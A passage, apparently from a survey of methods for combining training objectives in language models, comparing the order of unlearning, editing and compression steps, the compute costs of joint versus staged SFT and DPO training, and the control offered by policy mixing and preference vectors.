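Gradient difference makes unwanted text less likely while trying to preserve the model's predictions on other text. When the researchers combined it with fine-tuned edits, edit success was 0.99 in the better order and 0.32 in the other. RMU, which works on internal representations, almost removed this gap. Since both methods were used to unlearn the same topics, the difference must come from how they unlearn them.

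No single order worked best in every case. Pruning, which sets some parameters to zero, usually did less damage to edits when it came first. GPTQ worked better after editing and AWQ before it, while unlearning generally worked better before compression. General ability scores often didn't reflect these effects. For MEMIT edits and one pruning method, the order changed edit success by 0.24 but left MMLU scores practically unchanged. A developer who checked only general ability after each step could miss that a later step had undone an earlier change.

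### Cost, control and missing comparisons

A weighted sum of rewards usually takes the least compute, because it needs only one gradient. SFT and DPO use different data, so computing both losses at every step takes more compute. In the experiments by Fernando and colleagues, doing so increased running time by up to 58% over staged training, while ALRIGHT added very little. Preference vectors need two DPO runs per objective, so four objectives take eight runs, but a developer can add another objective later without repeating the earlier runs.

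PRISM shifts more of the computation to generation. With three rewards, it runs four policies for every token. On eight H800 GPUs, this raised the time per response only from 2.01 to 2.12 seconds, because the policies ran in parallel. Computation still grows with the number of policies, which would matter more on a fully used server.

Mixing policies or parameters gives more control after training. In PRISM's tool-calling experiment, raising one policy's weight to 0.55, with the other two at 0.25, gave the best result on that policy's reward among the three settings tested. But emphasising one reward can damage another. When asked to buy cinema tickets, the model called the purchasing tool if more weight was on correctness, but wrote a valid call to a tool that looks up show times if more weight was on format. When Liang and colleagues tested 25 pairs of coefficients between −1 and 1, helpfulness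 and harmlessness changed smoothly, which supports sense (c) over that range.

Adjusting stage lengths gives much poorer control. On Pythia-1B, training with five times as much DPO as SFT still left the model biased towards SFT, which came last. Varying ALRIGHT's λ spread the final losses more evenly on that model. But on Llama-3-8B, ALRIGHT's win rate didn't rise steadily as λ increased, so a predictable balance between training losses may not carry over to the model's behaviour.

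Fernando and colleagues make the most direct of these comparisons, and their results favour joint training over long stages. The evidence on the other two routes is less clear. PRISM's baselines all combine rewards, and none mixes independently trained policies or merges their parameters. Liang and colleagues compare preference vectors with several joint methods, but not with a plain weighted sum of the two DPO losses. Kurennoy and colleagues compare ways to sample from a mixture, so their results don't show whether joint training would have produced a better model. A fair test would use the same data, training algorithm and total number of updates for every route, and tune the weights of the single loss as carefully as the coefficients used for mixing. It would also include the single-objective models as baselines, to measure how much of each model's gain remains after combining.
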